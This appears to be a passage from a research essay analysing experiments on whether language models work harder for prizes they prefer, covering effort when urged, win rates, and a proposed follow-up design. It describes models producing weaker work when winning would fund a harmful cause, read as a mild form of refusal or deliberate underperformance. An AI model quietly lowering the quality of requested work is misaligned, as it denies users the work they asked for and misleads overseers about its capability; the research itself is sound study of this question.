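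That argument is too strong. The computation behind each token may be fixed, but a model can vary how many tokens it writes and whether it uses them to check its work. The tasks were also poorly suited to detecting the effect of an incentive. The models solved every addition problem, so they had no room to improve. They solved only 25 percent of the Sudokus, and Belotti and colleagues attribute such failures to limits of ability that no payment would remove.

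Zhou and Ackerman tested the full-effort explanation by keeping the prize constant and adding a passage to some prompts that urged the model to do well. Work from those prompts won 76.8 percent of comparisons, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2 percent. The models had therefore not been producing the best work they could. But work done for a highly preferred prize won only 48.6 percent of comparisons against work from the same baseline prompt.

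Some of this improvement may be a change of style, since the urging made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones. But the reply that the models were already making full effort holds only if they could not have pleased the judges more. They clearly could, because they did so when the prompt urged them to, though not when a preferred prize was at stake.

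A weaker form of the reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that training a model to be helpful may make it work as hard as the prompt seems to require, whatever the incentive. The model could then work harder, but an incentive would change little because the request already determines its effort. Slama and colleagues suggest something similar as one explanation for their small effects. If they are right, preferences might matter more when the user hasn't asked for a good result.

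The stakes did affect quality in one case. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work from a competition with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So a sentence about consequences can change how well a model writes. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the drop may be a milder form of refusal rather than a response to the models' own rankings.

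Animals also don't always work hardest for what they choose. The rats that chose sweet water over cocaine, for example, worked harder for cocaine. Researchers don't conclude from this that the rats' choices were meaningless. Zhou and Ackerman's results are strong evidence that a ranking of imagined outcomes doesn't predict how hard a model will work for them, at least in these seven models and four tasks. They are weaker evidence about tasks that a model gets to do, because nobody funded the prizes.

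An experimenter could close that gap with a prize that the software can deliver. The model would translate a passage after being told that a good translation earns a question from its favourite category and a poor one earns a question from its least favourite. Other runs would swap the two rewards. The software would then deliver the question the model had earned. If the translations were equally good in both cases, even when the prompt hadn't asked for high quality, the model's choices between questions would predict which question it picks but not how hard it works to get it.
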